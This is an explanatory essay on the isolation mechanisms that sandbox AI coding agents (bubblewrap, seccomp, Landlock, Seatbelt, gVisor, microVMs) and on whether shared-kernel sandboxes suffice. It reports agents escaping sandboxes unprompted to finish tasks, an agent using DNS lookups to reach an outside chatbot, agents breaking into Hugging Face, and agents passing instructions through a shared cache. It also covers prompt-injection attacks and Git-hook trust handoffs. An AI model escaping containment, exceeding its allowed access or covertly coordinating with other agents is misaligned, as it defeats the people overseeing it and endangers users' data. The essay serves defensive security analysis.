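# What happens to old isolation mechanisms when AI agents bring new attackers to them

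## Isolation mechanisms and the sandboxes built on them for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. For agents that write software, the main tool is the command line, so the model's output runs as programs on somebody's computer. Those programs can delete files, read passwords or send data away, either by mistake or because somebody has manipulated the model. Developers therefore confine them with isolation mechanisms, which are features of hardware, an operating system or a language runtime that limit what a program can see or change.

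Nearly all of these mechanisms are older than AI agents. Engineers built them to share mainframes, package server software or contain faulty desktop applications. A legacy mechanism is one of these older mechanisms that is now used to confine agents. A sandbox consists of the isolation mechanisms around a program, the policy that sets what they allow, and the network rules.

When earlier isolation mechanisms were reused, some met attackers their designers had not planned for, and vendors then abandoned, repaired or replaced them. People who build and attack agent sandboxes disagree about whether this will happen again, and much of their disagreement is about what the mechanisms do when an agent runs a command.

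### One command, from the prompt to the kernel

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a project's tests on a laptop. The model, which runs on a remote server, sends back a shell command as text, and a program on the laptop called the harness is responsible for running it. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation describes what happens next if the user has turned the sandbox on.

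The harness first checks the text of the command against its permission rules. The text is a poor guide to what the command will do, since a command named "test" will run whatever script the project's author put behind that name. So the harness runs the command in a sandbox, using a tool called bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac.

The test runner is now an ordinary process, which the processor runs in a restricted mode. It can calculate and use its own memory, but it cannot directly access the disk, the network card or the memory of other programs. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, has that privilege. To open a file, the process makes a system call. It puts the call's number and arguments in an agreed place and passes control to the kernel, which either does the work or returns an error. Linux has more than 300 such calls. An isolation mechanism can change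 the results the kernel returns, reduce the calls that reach the kernel, or run the process on a different kernel.

If the tests write a log file in the project folder, the kernel allows it, because the policy permits writes to the working directory and a temporary directory. A write to the user's shell settings fails. A few files inside the project folder, including the agent's settings, are also read-only, because a command that could edit them could cause something to run outside the sandbox later. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, but the user can block those paths.

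Next the tests try to download a package. On Linux the command has no direct network access and can connect only through a relay to a proxy, which the harness runs on the laptop outside the sandbox. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks every connection except to that proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so in the ordinary interactive mode the developer is asked the first time whether to allow the domain. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check where data are going but not what they contain. Any program the command starts inherits these limits.

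The sandbox also has a deliberate bypass. When it blocks a connection, the harness includes the blocked host's name in the result that the model reads, and the model may ask to rerun the command without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the developer, approval from a second model, or no approval. An administrator can disable these retries. The agent's own file tools and the helper programs it starts always run outside the sandbox.

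These sandboxes exist mostly because human attention is limited. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The sandbox cut those prompts by 84%. This makes work more pleasant, but it also means relying on a kernel feature where a person used to check each command, however carelessly.

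### What each mechanism restricts and what it leaves open

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes a private version of something the kernel normally shares, such as the file tree, process list, network devices or user accounts. The processes cannot name anything missing from that version, so they cannot request it. But their system calls still go to the same kernel that serves the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel can let them escape.

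User namespaces let an ordinary user act as administrator within a private namespace, so an agent can set up a sandbox without asking for a password. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the documentation of a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxed commands on Linux run as the administrator of such a namespace. The feature also exposes parts of the kernel that only real administrators could reach before, and Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has restricted it by default since version 24.04. To get past the restriction, Anthropic has the user make an exception for bubblewrap alone, and Cursor ships an equivalent exception with its desktop package. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the company's Codex agent as it stood in June 2026, advised installing bubblewrap and also offered a setting that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. That setting lets the sandbox run but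 weakens another of the laptop's protections.

Bubblewrap is a small program that builds a sandbox from namespaces. It creates a new file tree from the directories its caller lists, makes some of them read-only, and starts the command inside. It has no policy of its own, so two products that use it can permit quite different things.

Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make. The kernel checks each call against a filter before acting on it. The filter can check the call's number and raw arguments but not the memory those arguments point to, so it can stop a process from opening files altogether but can't distinguish between filenames. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists seccomp alongside bubblewrap as the default for Codex on Linux. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Blocking them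 matters because the service at the other end may have far more power than the sandboxed command.

Landlock can restrict some things that seccomp cannot. A program lists the directories it still needs and gives up access to the others, for itself and everything it starts, without needing administrator rights. What Landlock can restrict depends on the kernel version, because Linux developers have added more kinds of access over successive releases. Cursor requires Linux 6.2 or later. Landlock doesn't block actions for which the installed version has no rule, and the program can still reach the kernel as before.

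On a Mac, Seatbelt handles restrictions that Linux divides among several mechanisms. A profile lists permitted operations, and the kernel checks it when a process tries to open a file, make a connection or send a message to another application. The command sandbox-exec starts a program under a chosen profile. Apple's manual marks the command as deprecated, but agent products still rely on it. Seatbelt doesn't block anything the profile permits, so a sandboxed program can still reach any system service behind a permitted channel.

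A container combines namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, usually a seccomp filter, and an image holding the files a piece of software needs. Containers, bubblewrap and Seatbelt all produce shared-kernel sandboxes, whose contents use the host's kernel. Ghosh (2026) writes in *Tracekit Box* that, as a result, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them.

Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that acts as a substitute kernel for a container. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, making a narrower set of requests to the real kernel. This slows the container down. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on the company's servers during chats on claude.ai.

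A virtual machine goes further by giving the confined program a simulated computer with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that divides the real machine, relies on the processor to isolate the virtual machine, so a program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The program can still access whatever the owner passes in. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that contains the folder the user has chosen and little else from the host. The user's credentials stay outside.

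MicroVMs are virtual machines cut down for speed, with their own kernel and only a few emulated devices. According to Ghosh, Amazon's Firecracker boots one in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a fresh machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent its own microVM. The agent has administrator rights inside it because Docker treats the hypervisor as the boundary and does not depend on anything within the guest. But if the user shares a project folder in the ordinary way, the agent edits the same files that the host uses, and no boundary applies to those edits.

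Windows shows how much a mechanism's original purpose can matter. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI's engineers rejected the existing Windows options. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs it comes across. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the developer's actual files and tools, and it is not available on Windows Home. Using integrity labels would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the machine. OpenAI instead built its sandbox from older parts: separate local user accounts, firewall rules tied to one of them, and restricted tokens, which make Windows check each write a second time against an identity that exists only for the sandbox.

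At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft released the Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC), which it built to sandbox agents. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) presents it as the first native solution from an operating system maker. GitHub (2026) announced on 2 June that the local sandbox of its Copilot agent uses MXC on macOS, Linux and Windows. MXC partly repackages existing mechanisms. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, an independent guide, reports that it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

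Zed's *Sandboxing* describes a code editor that uses bubblewrap on Linux, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes five methods the user can choose from. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a new microVM sandbox for the Mac, surveys smaller products. The table gives years of first release and describes the products as their makers or these surveys did in 2026.

| Mechanism | Year | First purpose | Agent products | Described by |
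|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | 1960s | Sharing one mainframe among many users | Claude Cowork; Claude Code's cloud sessions | Anthropic, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* |
| Restricted tokens (Windows) | 2000 | Running a program with fewer rights than its user | Codex on Windows | Wiesen |
| Namespaces (Linux) | 2002 | Giving processes their own view of the file tree | Claude Code, Cursor | Anthropic, Cursor |
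| Seccomp (Linux) | 2005 | Running strangers' calculations on rented processor time | Codex; Claude Code as an option | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | 2007 | Containing system services | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot; Gemini CLI as an option | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor, Google |
| Docker containers | 2013 | Packaging and moving server software | Gemini CLI as an option; Yolobox | Google, Prasakis |
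| Bubblewrap (Linux) | 2016 | Confining desktop applications | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Zed; Cursor as a fallback | Anthropic, OpenAI, Zed, Cursor |
| gVisor | 2018 | Running untrusted containers in Google's cloud | claude.ai; Gemini CLI as an option | Anthropic, Google |
| MicroVMs (Firecracker) | 2018 | Separating customers of Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services | E2B, Vercel Sandbox | Prasakis |
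| Landlock (Linux) | 2021 | Letting ordinary programs restrict themselves | Cursor, nono | Cursor, Prasakis |
| ProcessContainer in MXC (Windows) | 2026 | Running code from agents | Copilot on Windows | GitHub |

Some of these entries will go out of date. Docker's current product uses microVMs, but the experimental preview Docker announced in *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* used containers. Codex moved its Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115, but Holmwood still listed it as using Landlock in June 2026.

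The table also doesn't show how many people have a sandbox switched on. Codex applies one by default. Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on, and by default it runs commands unconfined if a required component is missing. The blogger DeepakNess found that the sandbox in Google's Antigravity editor was off by default and available only on the Mac. DeepakNess tried it, then turned it off because it kept prompting for the same repair. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited the respondents through his own professional network and university, and treats the figure as an informal signal.

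### Four kinds of new attacker

Talk of "new attackers" in this field covers several different parties, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

The attacker that security teams mention most is an outsider who never touches the computer. The outsider uses prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's introductory notes, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. Bubblewrap was first used to sandbox desktop applications, and making a document viewer misbehave took a programming flaw in the viewer and the skill to exploit it. A coding agent runs commands as part of its normal work, so persuasive text may be enough, and the agent already has access to the user's files and perhaps credentials.

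Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and about 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. Those rates are good for a model, but a security boundary needs to be more reliable. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the employee, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped the attack.

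The agent can also be the attacker, with no outsider involved, when the sandbox blocks its task and it looks for a way around. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a job. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover. Prasakis cites another OpenAI case, in which an agent used a chain of flaws to leave its sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

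These mechanisms first confined ordinary programs such as servers, which respond to a kernel error by logging it, retrying or stopping. An agent can read the error, work out what caused it and try something else, for as long as its budget lasts. A human intruder can do that too, but has to get in first, while the agent starts inside with the user's permission. Better models do not obviously help, because in Anthropic's experience they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding paths that nobody thought to forbid.

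The kernel cannot distinguish an agent hijacked by a stranger from one that is overeager. Prasakis therefore treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility. The reason still matters for reducing how often agents behave this way, because screening what an agent reads helps prevent hijacking but does not curb overeagerness.

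Other attackers use AI tools to find flaws in the isolation mechanisms themselves. They don't need access to anyone's agent, because the source code of Linux, bubblewrap and Firecracker is public, and they need less human labour than earlier attackers did. The designers of these mechanisms could assume that few people were able to find a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) in a kernel or hypervisor, and that those few would spend their time on valuable targets. If a model can read the code, old and obscure code becomes worth searching too. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the possible damage from its Claude Mythos Preview model too great for release. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders have hardened critical systems. These attackers also threaten companies that run containers but don't use coding agents, because their containers rely on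 the same kernel.

Popularity attracts the last group, security researchers looking for a good target. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that appeared in November 2025, had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, the site's measure of popularity, by May 2026. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) counts over 100 entries for it in the public catalogue of software flaws, five of them critical and 41 of high severity. These flaws are in the agent, not in any isolation mechanism, and it is hard to tell how much of the count is due to weak code and how much to the number of people looking for flaws.

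Most such researchers report what they find, so they are attackers only in the technical sense. They have an advantage over bubblewrap's early critics because they can compare many similar products. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) examined 14 sandboxes for a security firm and found a way that each type of isolation they looked at could fail. When half a dozen agents depend on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, an idea that works against one is worth trying on the others. The agents are most likely to differ in the new code around the old mechanism.

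### Why an isolation claim needs a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what that attacker is assumed to be able to do. Without one, "the sandbox blocks network access" is ambiguous, as OpenAI's first attempt on Windows shows. To avoid asking for administrator rights, Wiesen's team set variables that pointed ordinary tools at a dead address, so Git and the package installers failed to connect. This blocked much of the traffic from an agent that installs packages without asking, but none from a program that ignores those variables and opens its own connection. Wiesen calls the protection advisory. The later version's firewall rules block both, which is why the team accepted the need for administrator rights.

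Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt, because it shares the host's kernel yet enforces a detailed policy within it. How the mechanisms compare also depends on whether the attacker has a kernel flaw to exploit or is looking for files the policy fails to protect. A microVM makes a kernel flaw much harder to exploit but adds no protection against an agent that only damages the project folder it was given.

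Vendors choose differently for the same reason. For claude.ai, Anthropic has to protect its own servers and keep customers apart. Claude Code has to protect a developer's laptop, and Anthropic relies on the developer to judge commands when asked. Most Cowork users cannot judge a shell command, so its boundary has to hold without their help. OpenAI confines Codex on a laptop with a shared-kernel sandbox, but OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers who deploy agents to use isolated machines, such as virtual machines, and separate ones for users who must not share data. The approaches differ because a server may have thousands of users who do not trust each other, while a laptop usually has only one user to protect.

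A threat model also determines which parts of a system to inspect. The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that a confined program can reach and might misuse. In a shared-kernel sandbox, it includes every system call the filter allows and the kernel code that handles those calls. In a microVM, the program mostly can't reach the host's kernel directly, but it can reach the hypervisor and its few devices. Both attack surfaces also include the network proxy, the shared folders and any channel to an outside service. Prasakis sorts these by whether they cross the boundary between the sandbox and the host or the one between the sandbox and the rest of the world. A design can protect the first boundary well but neglect the second.

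What counts as an escape also depends on these choices. A confined program escapes when it has an effect outside its sandbox that the policy forbids. OpenAI's research agent escaped when it reached a chatbot through name lookups, although Ghosh's account mentions no broken kernel or hypervisor. A command that reads a private key in Claude Code's default sandbox has not escaped, because the default policy allows it. A command that does harm after the user approves a retry outside the sandbox has not escaped either. Such cases can hurt the user as badly as an escape, but counts of escapes leave them out. A vendor with a loose policy will have fewer escapes to report than a vendor with a strict one.

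Ghosh states the assumptions behind his claims for his own system, Tracekit Box, which runs each job in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. He assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the microVM, including the guest's kernel, but not the host, the person who approves connections, or the separate program that signs the record of what happened. Under those assumptions, he guarantees that every outbound connection gets a decision before it opens. He gives no guarantee about what an approved host receives, and he notes that some approved hosts could pass the user's data on.

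## Replace the old mechanisms, or keep them and fix what surrounds them

Ghosh's system gives every job its own kernel, but most coding agents on laptops still share the host's kernel. Some security practitioners expect these shared-kernel sandboxes to fail as earlier reused mechanisms did, and want each agent to have its own kernel. Others think the old mechanisms mostly work. They blame loose policies, careless configuration and the ordinary programs that run beside the sandbox, and would fix those first.

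### The case for a separate kernel

The first argument is about the size of the shared kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, an essay for engineers, puts it at 40 million lines of C. Much of that code is for hardware that any given computer doesn't have, but the network code, file caches and memory allocators serve every container on the machine. A separate kernel moves these functions inside the sandbox, so the host handles only simpler requests, such as reading a block of data from a disk.

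Edera sells software that gives each workload its own kernel, so it profits if people accept this argument. In *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security*, Edera points out that the kernel treats a container as an ordinary process with a few extra pointers. It also argues that kernels stay unpatched for too long. Replacing a container image is easy, but replacing a kernel usually requires restarting the machine, so operators put it off. Edera examined a memory flaw in the kernel's packet filter that ransomware groups were still using in late 2025, although Linux developers had fixed it in early 2024.

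Edera writes about servers shared by hundreds of customers who don't trust each other. It contrasts them with the setting kernel-hardening projects are meant for, where one user runs mostly trusted code on one machine. A developer's laptop still has one user, but if an agent installs strangers' packages on it, the code is no longer mostly trusted.

Another argument, from original purpose, is that nobody built these mechanisms to hold hostile code. Help Net Security's *Containers are just processes* makes the point most strongly and says that namespaces were never meant to be security boundaries. The best evidence comes from Eric Biederman, who proposed in 2006 that Linux extend namespaces beyond the file tree. Commenting as ebiederm (2007) in *What chroot() is really for*, on the Linux news site LWN, he wrote that namespaces can improve security but that this "isn't their primary point".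 He presented them mainly as a way to make an application appear to have the machine to itself.

A mechanism's original purpose matters because programmers check their code against the callers they expect. User namespaces, for example, let ordinary users reach code written for administrators. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, lists several flaws that resulted.

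But Biederman's comment doesn't support everything that Help Net Security claims. He also wrote that the file-tree namespace has the effect of chroot, an older Unix command that confines a program to one directory, without chroot's escape. For more strength, he suggested adding AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems that enforce access rules on programs. People who want to keep the old mechanisms also recommend adding layers. Flaws in user namespaces now get entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, which suggests that people now treat these namespaces as a security boundary, even if that wasn't their original purpose. That purpose is a reason to expect flaws in code written before anyone planned for attackers, but it doesn't show that repairs will fail.

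In *Do containers still contain?*, Rory McCune (2026) says people always knew that containers isolate less well than virtual machines, but not how much less. Few people used to have the skill to turn a kernel flaw into a container escape. McCune had a language model do it for $13, working from a published flaw that Linux developers had already patched. He now advises anyone whose containers might run an attacker's code to assume that the attacker can reach the host.

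McCune still sees a place for containers where the owner's threat model allows them. A container is a poor choice for a coding agent that reads untrusted web pages, because a successful prompt injection gives an outsider the foothold he describes.

### The case for keeping the mechanisms

Pillar Security, a firm that tests AI products, spent several months attacking the sandboxes of four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent escaped without having to break the sandbox directly, by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. A trust handoff is the point where the trusted program does this.

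A software project's folder can contain build scripts, task lists for the editor, and hooks, which are small programs that the version-control tool Git starts automatically. Developers' tools have long treated these files as the owner's instructions. Once an agent can edit them, permission to write in the project folder may amount to permission to run something outside the sandbox later.

Cohen and colleagues therefore want vendors to consider what other programs do with an agent's files, as well as what the agent itself can run and write. Their policy would deny everything by default, require approval before an agent changes a file that can start a program, and keep the agent away from powerful background services. Helper programs would run under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. None of this needs a new isolation mechanism, but it adds approval prompts, which users already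 tend to approve with little scrutiny.

Pillar has a commercial interest too, since it sells a product that monitors trust handoffs. Its choice of target also affects its findings, because a firm that audits coding agents looks for faults in those agents, and a flaw in Linux would not be specific to Cursor or Codex. The results show that trust handoffs are a common weakness, but not how many of the same sandboxes would have withstood an attack on the kernel.

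Red Hat sells a version of Linux and a container platform called OpenShift. Sean Rickerd, a technical marketing manager there, argues that a kernel attack has to get through several steps and that a good architecture can stop it at any of them. In his test, OpenShift's access rules blocked a known exploit even though the kernel was still vulnerable. His claim is about the layers together, and Red Hat's own Dan Walsh has long said that "Containers do not contain," according to Aqua Security's *Container Security*. In *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers*, Frazelle makes a similar argument for Docker's default settings, saying that a second layer forces the attacker to find a second flaw.

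Red Hat's result may not carry over to a laptop. Its protections stopped the container from creating or fully using user namespaces, but bubblewrap usually needs them to build its sandbox. A vendor has to take an extra step to forbid the agent's commands from creating more user namespaces once the sandbox is running.

The old mechanisms have also long been used against hostile material. Any web page may be an attack, so Google's Chrome browser confines the code that handles web pages, using namespaces and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac. Flatpak, which packages Linux desktop applications, starts them in bubblewrap.

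Still, browser engineers know which system calls their code needs and can block almost everything else. A coding agent runs whatever its task requires, so its policy leaves more of the kernel exposed. Chrome's record is therefore good evidence for seccomp with a strict filter, but weaker evidence for the looser filters that agents need.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for improving the old mechanisms. Its tool uses Landlock and seccomp for rules that it can set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact. A developer can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files with no network access, while another uses the network and sees only what the first passes along. An attacker who hijacks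 one stage gets only that stage's permissions, though they may still corrupt the data it passes on. A single microVM around the whole agent doesn't separate permissions this way.

Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and say a microVM remains the right choice when hostile customers share a machine. The two sides therefore agree on what to use on many servers, but they still disagree about a laptop with one user and an agent that might turn hostile.

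### What a separate kernel costs on a developer's machine

Wang and Zheng list typical start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker containers. Their own benchmarks cover only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If it runs thirty, starting a new Firecracker virtual machine for each would add about three seconds of waiting, compared with about one second for bubblewrap.

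Products that start one microVM for a whole session incur this overhead once. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a post by one of the outside experts Docker calls Captains, reports that the same website build took 1 minute 45 seconds on a laptop and 1 minute 29 seconds inside Docker's microVM. The author attributes the difference to noise. This is a single project, but it suggests that long sessions lose little speed.

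Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) claims that there is "no tradeoff", but the Captain's post, which Docker published six weeks later, describes several. Sandboxes can't share the layers of container images, so each one stores its own copy. The overhead of starting sandboxes accumulates when many are used for short tasks. On an Apple laptop, one component of the website build failed because the virtual machine used larger memory pages than it was built for, and the author took half an hour to find the cause.

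Compatibility is a bigger problem on Macs, where these microVMs run Linux. Prasakis says his own microVM sandbox can't test native Mac applications and lacks some Mac commands. Seatbelt has neither problem because the agent stays on macOS. Firecracker doesn't run on macOS or Windows, so Docker wrote new software to manage its virtual machines on Linux, macOS and Windows. Prasakis describes Docker's product as closed-source. A developer who switches to it gives up a shared kernel that many people have attacked and relies partly on newer code that few outsiders can read.

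Ease of use may decide which option most people choose. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's informal survey, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found file sharing slow or difficult. Only four complained of slowness, although Docker says that developers skip a sandbox if it is slow. The tools current users named most often were Docker's microVM product and full virtual machines.

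Better engineering can remove some of this friction. Prasakis tested five microVM sandboxes for 23 convenience features. His own and Docker's each had 19, while the other three had 12. He was scoring his own product, but he fixed the criteria in advance and published them. Convenience can also weaken isolation. His sandbox automatically shares the current folder and makes the agent's network services available on the host, and he lists both as accepted risks.

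The old mechanisms are easier to start with. Seatbelt comes with every Mac. On Linux, Anthropic asks users to install two packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, to add the exception for bubblewrap. But to also confine Claude Code's file tools and helper programs, Anthropic suggests running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. So some of the protection from a virtual machine comes from enclosing the whole agent, which doesn't require a separate kernel.

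A separate kernel also leaves trust handoffs in place if the agent edits the developer's real files. Docker's Captain acknowledges that an agent in a microVM can still change a Git hook, which won't appear in Git's usual list of changes and will later run on the laptop with the developer's privileges. The Captain recommends reviewing an agent's files like a contribution from a stranger. Docker also lets the agent work on a clone of the project, which protects the original folder, but the developer must still check the work before running it.

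### What Randal's history does to both arguments

Randal disputes the common belief that virtual machines are secure and containers are fast. An objection based on original purpose would apply to virtual machines too, since IBM's engineers developed them in the 1960s mainly to make better use of expensive mainframes. Interest faded in the 1980s, but Stanford researchers revived the idea in 1997 to run ordinary operating systems on large multiprocessor computers without extensive changes. Xen followed in 2003 and led to Amazon's cloud service. It stood out for measuring each customer's use precisely enough to bill for it.

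Containers descend from more security-minded designs than their critics suggest. Randal traces them to the capability systems of the 1960s, which gave each process an explicit list of the memory it could use. But Randal also finds that early versions of modern containers had preventable flaws, and suggests that security was not a main concern at first. The original designers' intentions therefore can't settle whether to replace containers or keep them.

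Randal also doubts the argument that hypervisors are more secure because they have less code. Less code offers only a vague potential for security, and many hypervisors had grown large and complex by 2019. Attackers had found flaws in them, often in the code that imitates hardware devices. A virtual machine can also still depend on the host's kernel, since part of the hypervisor may run inside that kernel.

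Processor flaws affected both designs. Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, let a program in a container read the host's memory, while virtual machines were safe from it because they ran a different kernel. A related flaw later that year was especially bad for virtual machines, because a program inside one could read memory belonging to the host or other customers.

This history weakens the claim that virtual machines are secure by design more than it weakens the case for microVMs. Randal treats Firecracker and Google's crosvm as exceptions because their engineers replaced a large device emulator with a much smaller program in a language that prevents many memory errors. Attack surface is the useful basis for comparing a microVM with a shared-kernel sandbox. The microVM's is probably smaller, but the advantage shrinks if the owner adds devices and shared folders to the microVM, or if the sandbox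 has a strict filter.

Randal thinks containers may have a long-term advantage, because their developers can replace one isolation feature without rebuilding the rest. Some designers no longer trust either approach. *Airlock* (2026) presents an agent sandbox designed to stay secure even if the host's operating system or hypervisor is compromised. It uses processor features that protect a virtual machine's memory from both, though the protection varies with the hardware.

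### What each side would have to see

Supporters of separate kernels predict that attackers will keep turning new kernel flaws into escapes with little effort. They should reconsider if capable models, given fresh flaws and plenty of time, usually failed to escape shared-kernel sandboxes with strict filters. They should also reconsider if hypervisor escapes became about as easy, since a separate kernel would then add little protection. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that Edera's product blocked 16 of 18 attacks from a public test outright. But Edera was testing its own product, and the attacks were designed for containers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the product would stop an attacker who targets the hypervisor.

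People who would keep the old mechanisms predict that most escapes will continue to come from policies and neighbouring programs. Evidence against their view would be agents regularly breaking through the kernel from carefully configured sandboxes with no trust handoffs left to exploit. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, is partly such a case. According to iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, the agents used a kernel flaw to leave a container, but they first had to take over a package server that they could reach over the network, so a neighbouring program failed before the kernel did. iximiuz Labs recommends moving untrusted work off shared kernels and also limiting credentials and monitoring more closely.

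Kernel escapes from coding agents may be rare today only because attackers find trust handoffs easier to exploit, so counting past escapes won't settle whether to replace the old mechanisms. A better test will come as vendors close those handoffs. If attackers then turn to the kernel and succeed about as often as before, the case for separate kernels on laptops becomes much stronger. If escapes become rare, many developers could reasonably keep the sandbox they have.

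## Whether any sandbox is enough, and whether scrutiny strengthens sandboxes

Both sides of the argument about kernels assume that a developer can rely on a well-chosen, well-configured sandbox. Some security researchers no longer believe that any sandbox can reliably contain the most capable agents. Browser makers and some leading Linux developers are more hopeful. They think an isolation mechanism becomes trustworthy when many people attack it and someone repairs the flaws they find, and that AI tools speed up both the attacks and the repairs.

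### Treating the agent as an intruder

Artem Dinaburg (2026) states the pessimistic view most bluntly in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. Dinaburg, who works for the security firm Trail of Bits, wrote it after an OpenAI model trained for security work broke out of his usual virtual machine three times. He advises treating such an agent as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled intruder, often working for a government, who stays with one target for months and tries another way in whenever one fails.

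A team that expects an intruder asks what an agent could reach after escaping the sandbox and how soon anyone would notice, as well as how strong the sandbox is. Dinaburg's recommendations, which Spiegel (2026) quotes in *AI エージェントを VM に入れれば安全か？*, start with a virtual machine designed to have a small attack surface. The owner should then grant as little network access and as few credentials as the job allows, keep logs, and watch the agent while it works. Each job should have a time limit and a fresh environment. The time limit matters because the model's great strength was persistence. It could work for about twelve hours, dropping failed approaches and trying others.

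A monitor can't identify a hostile agent just from the kinds of things it does. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, points out that a coding agent has to run shell commands, read and write files and make network calls, all of which an intruder can also do after taking over a program. Decoys avoid part of this difficulty. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel of security experts, recommends planting items such as fake credentials that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. A decoy can expose an intruder even if nobody has seen the intruder's technique before.

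Even if sandboxes fail less often, each failure may do more harm. Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, but the potential damage has grown with the agents' access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and its developers are more productive as a result. The models do sometimes use openings they find. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of test cases.

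In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Dinaburg and says of relying on a virtual machine, "It won't work." But the evidence comes from an ordinary virtual machine with many features. When Dinaburg put the same model in Firecracker, it crashed the host but did not escape, though he thinks it might have with more time. He had also told the model to escape, an instruction most coding agents don't have unless an outsider supplies it through prompt injection.

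The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not told to do so, but their sandbox may have been poor. Willison (2026) quotes the security engineer Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right software around it. Ptacek thinks the incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If he is right, the incident is weak evidence that capable agents defeat good sandboxes, and agents need less skill to defeat bad ones than many owners suppose. Ciaran Martin, a member of the SANS panel, likewise called the incident a failure of testing and containment, which engineers can fix.

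Dinaburg's advice to keep valuable credentials away from a sandbox still benefits an owner who can't tell whether the sandbox is good enough.

### Agents that influence each other through shared services

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026) raises a problem that a stronger boundary around each agent would not solve. Green teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University and says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In his example, the same group of OpenAI agents ran in separate sandboxes but fetched software through a shared package cache, which saves each machine from downloading its own copy. In a passage Willison quotes, Green writes that the agents discovered they could leave each other instructions in the cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did.

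The OpenAI agents had also exploited flaws in the software that ran this service, but Green's wider argument doesn't depend on such flaws. He asks the reader to replace the cache with email, Slack or shared documents, all of which exist to carry messages, and to replace the test agents with personal assistants belonging to different people. The result has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Here the worm would be a piece of text that hijacks an agent that reads it, and the agent would then send it to others.

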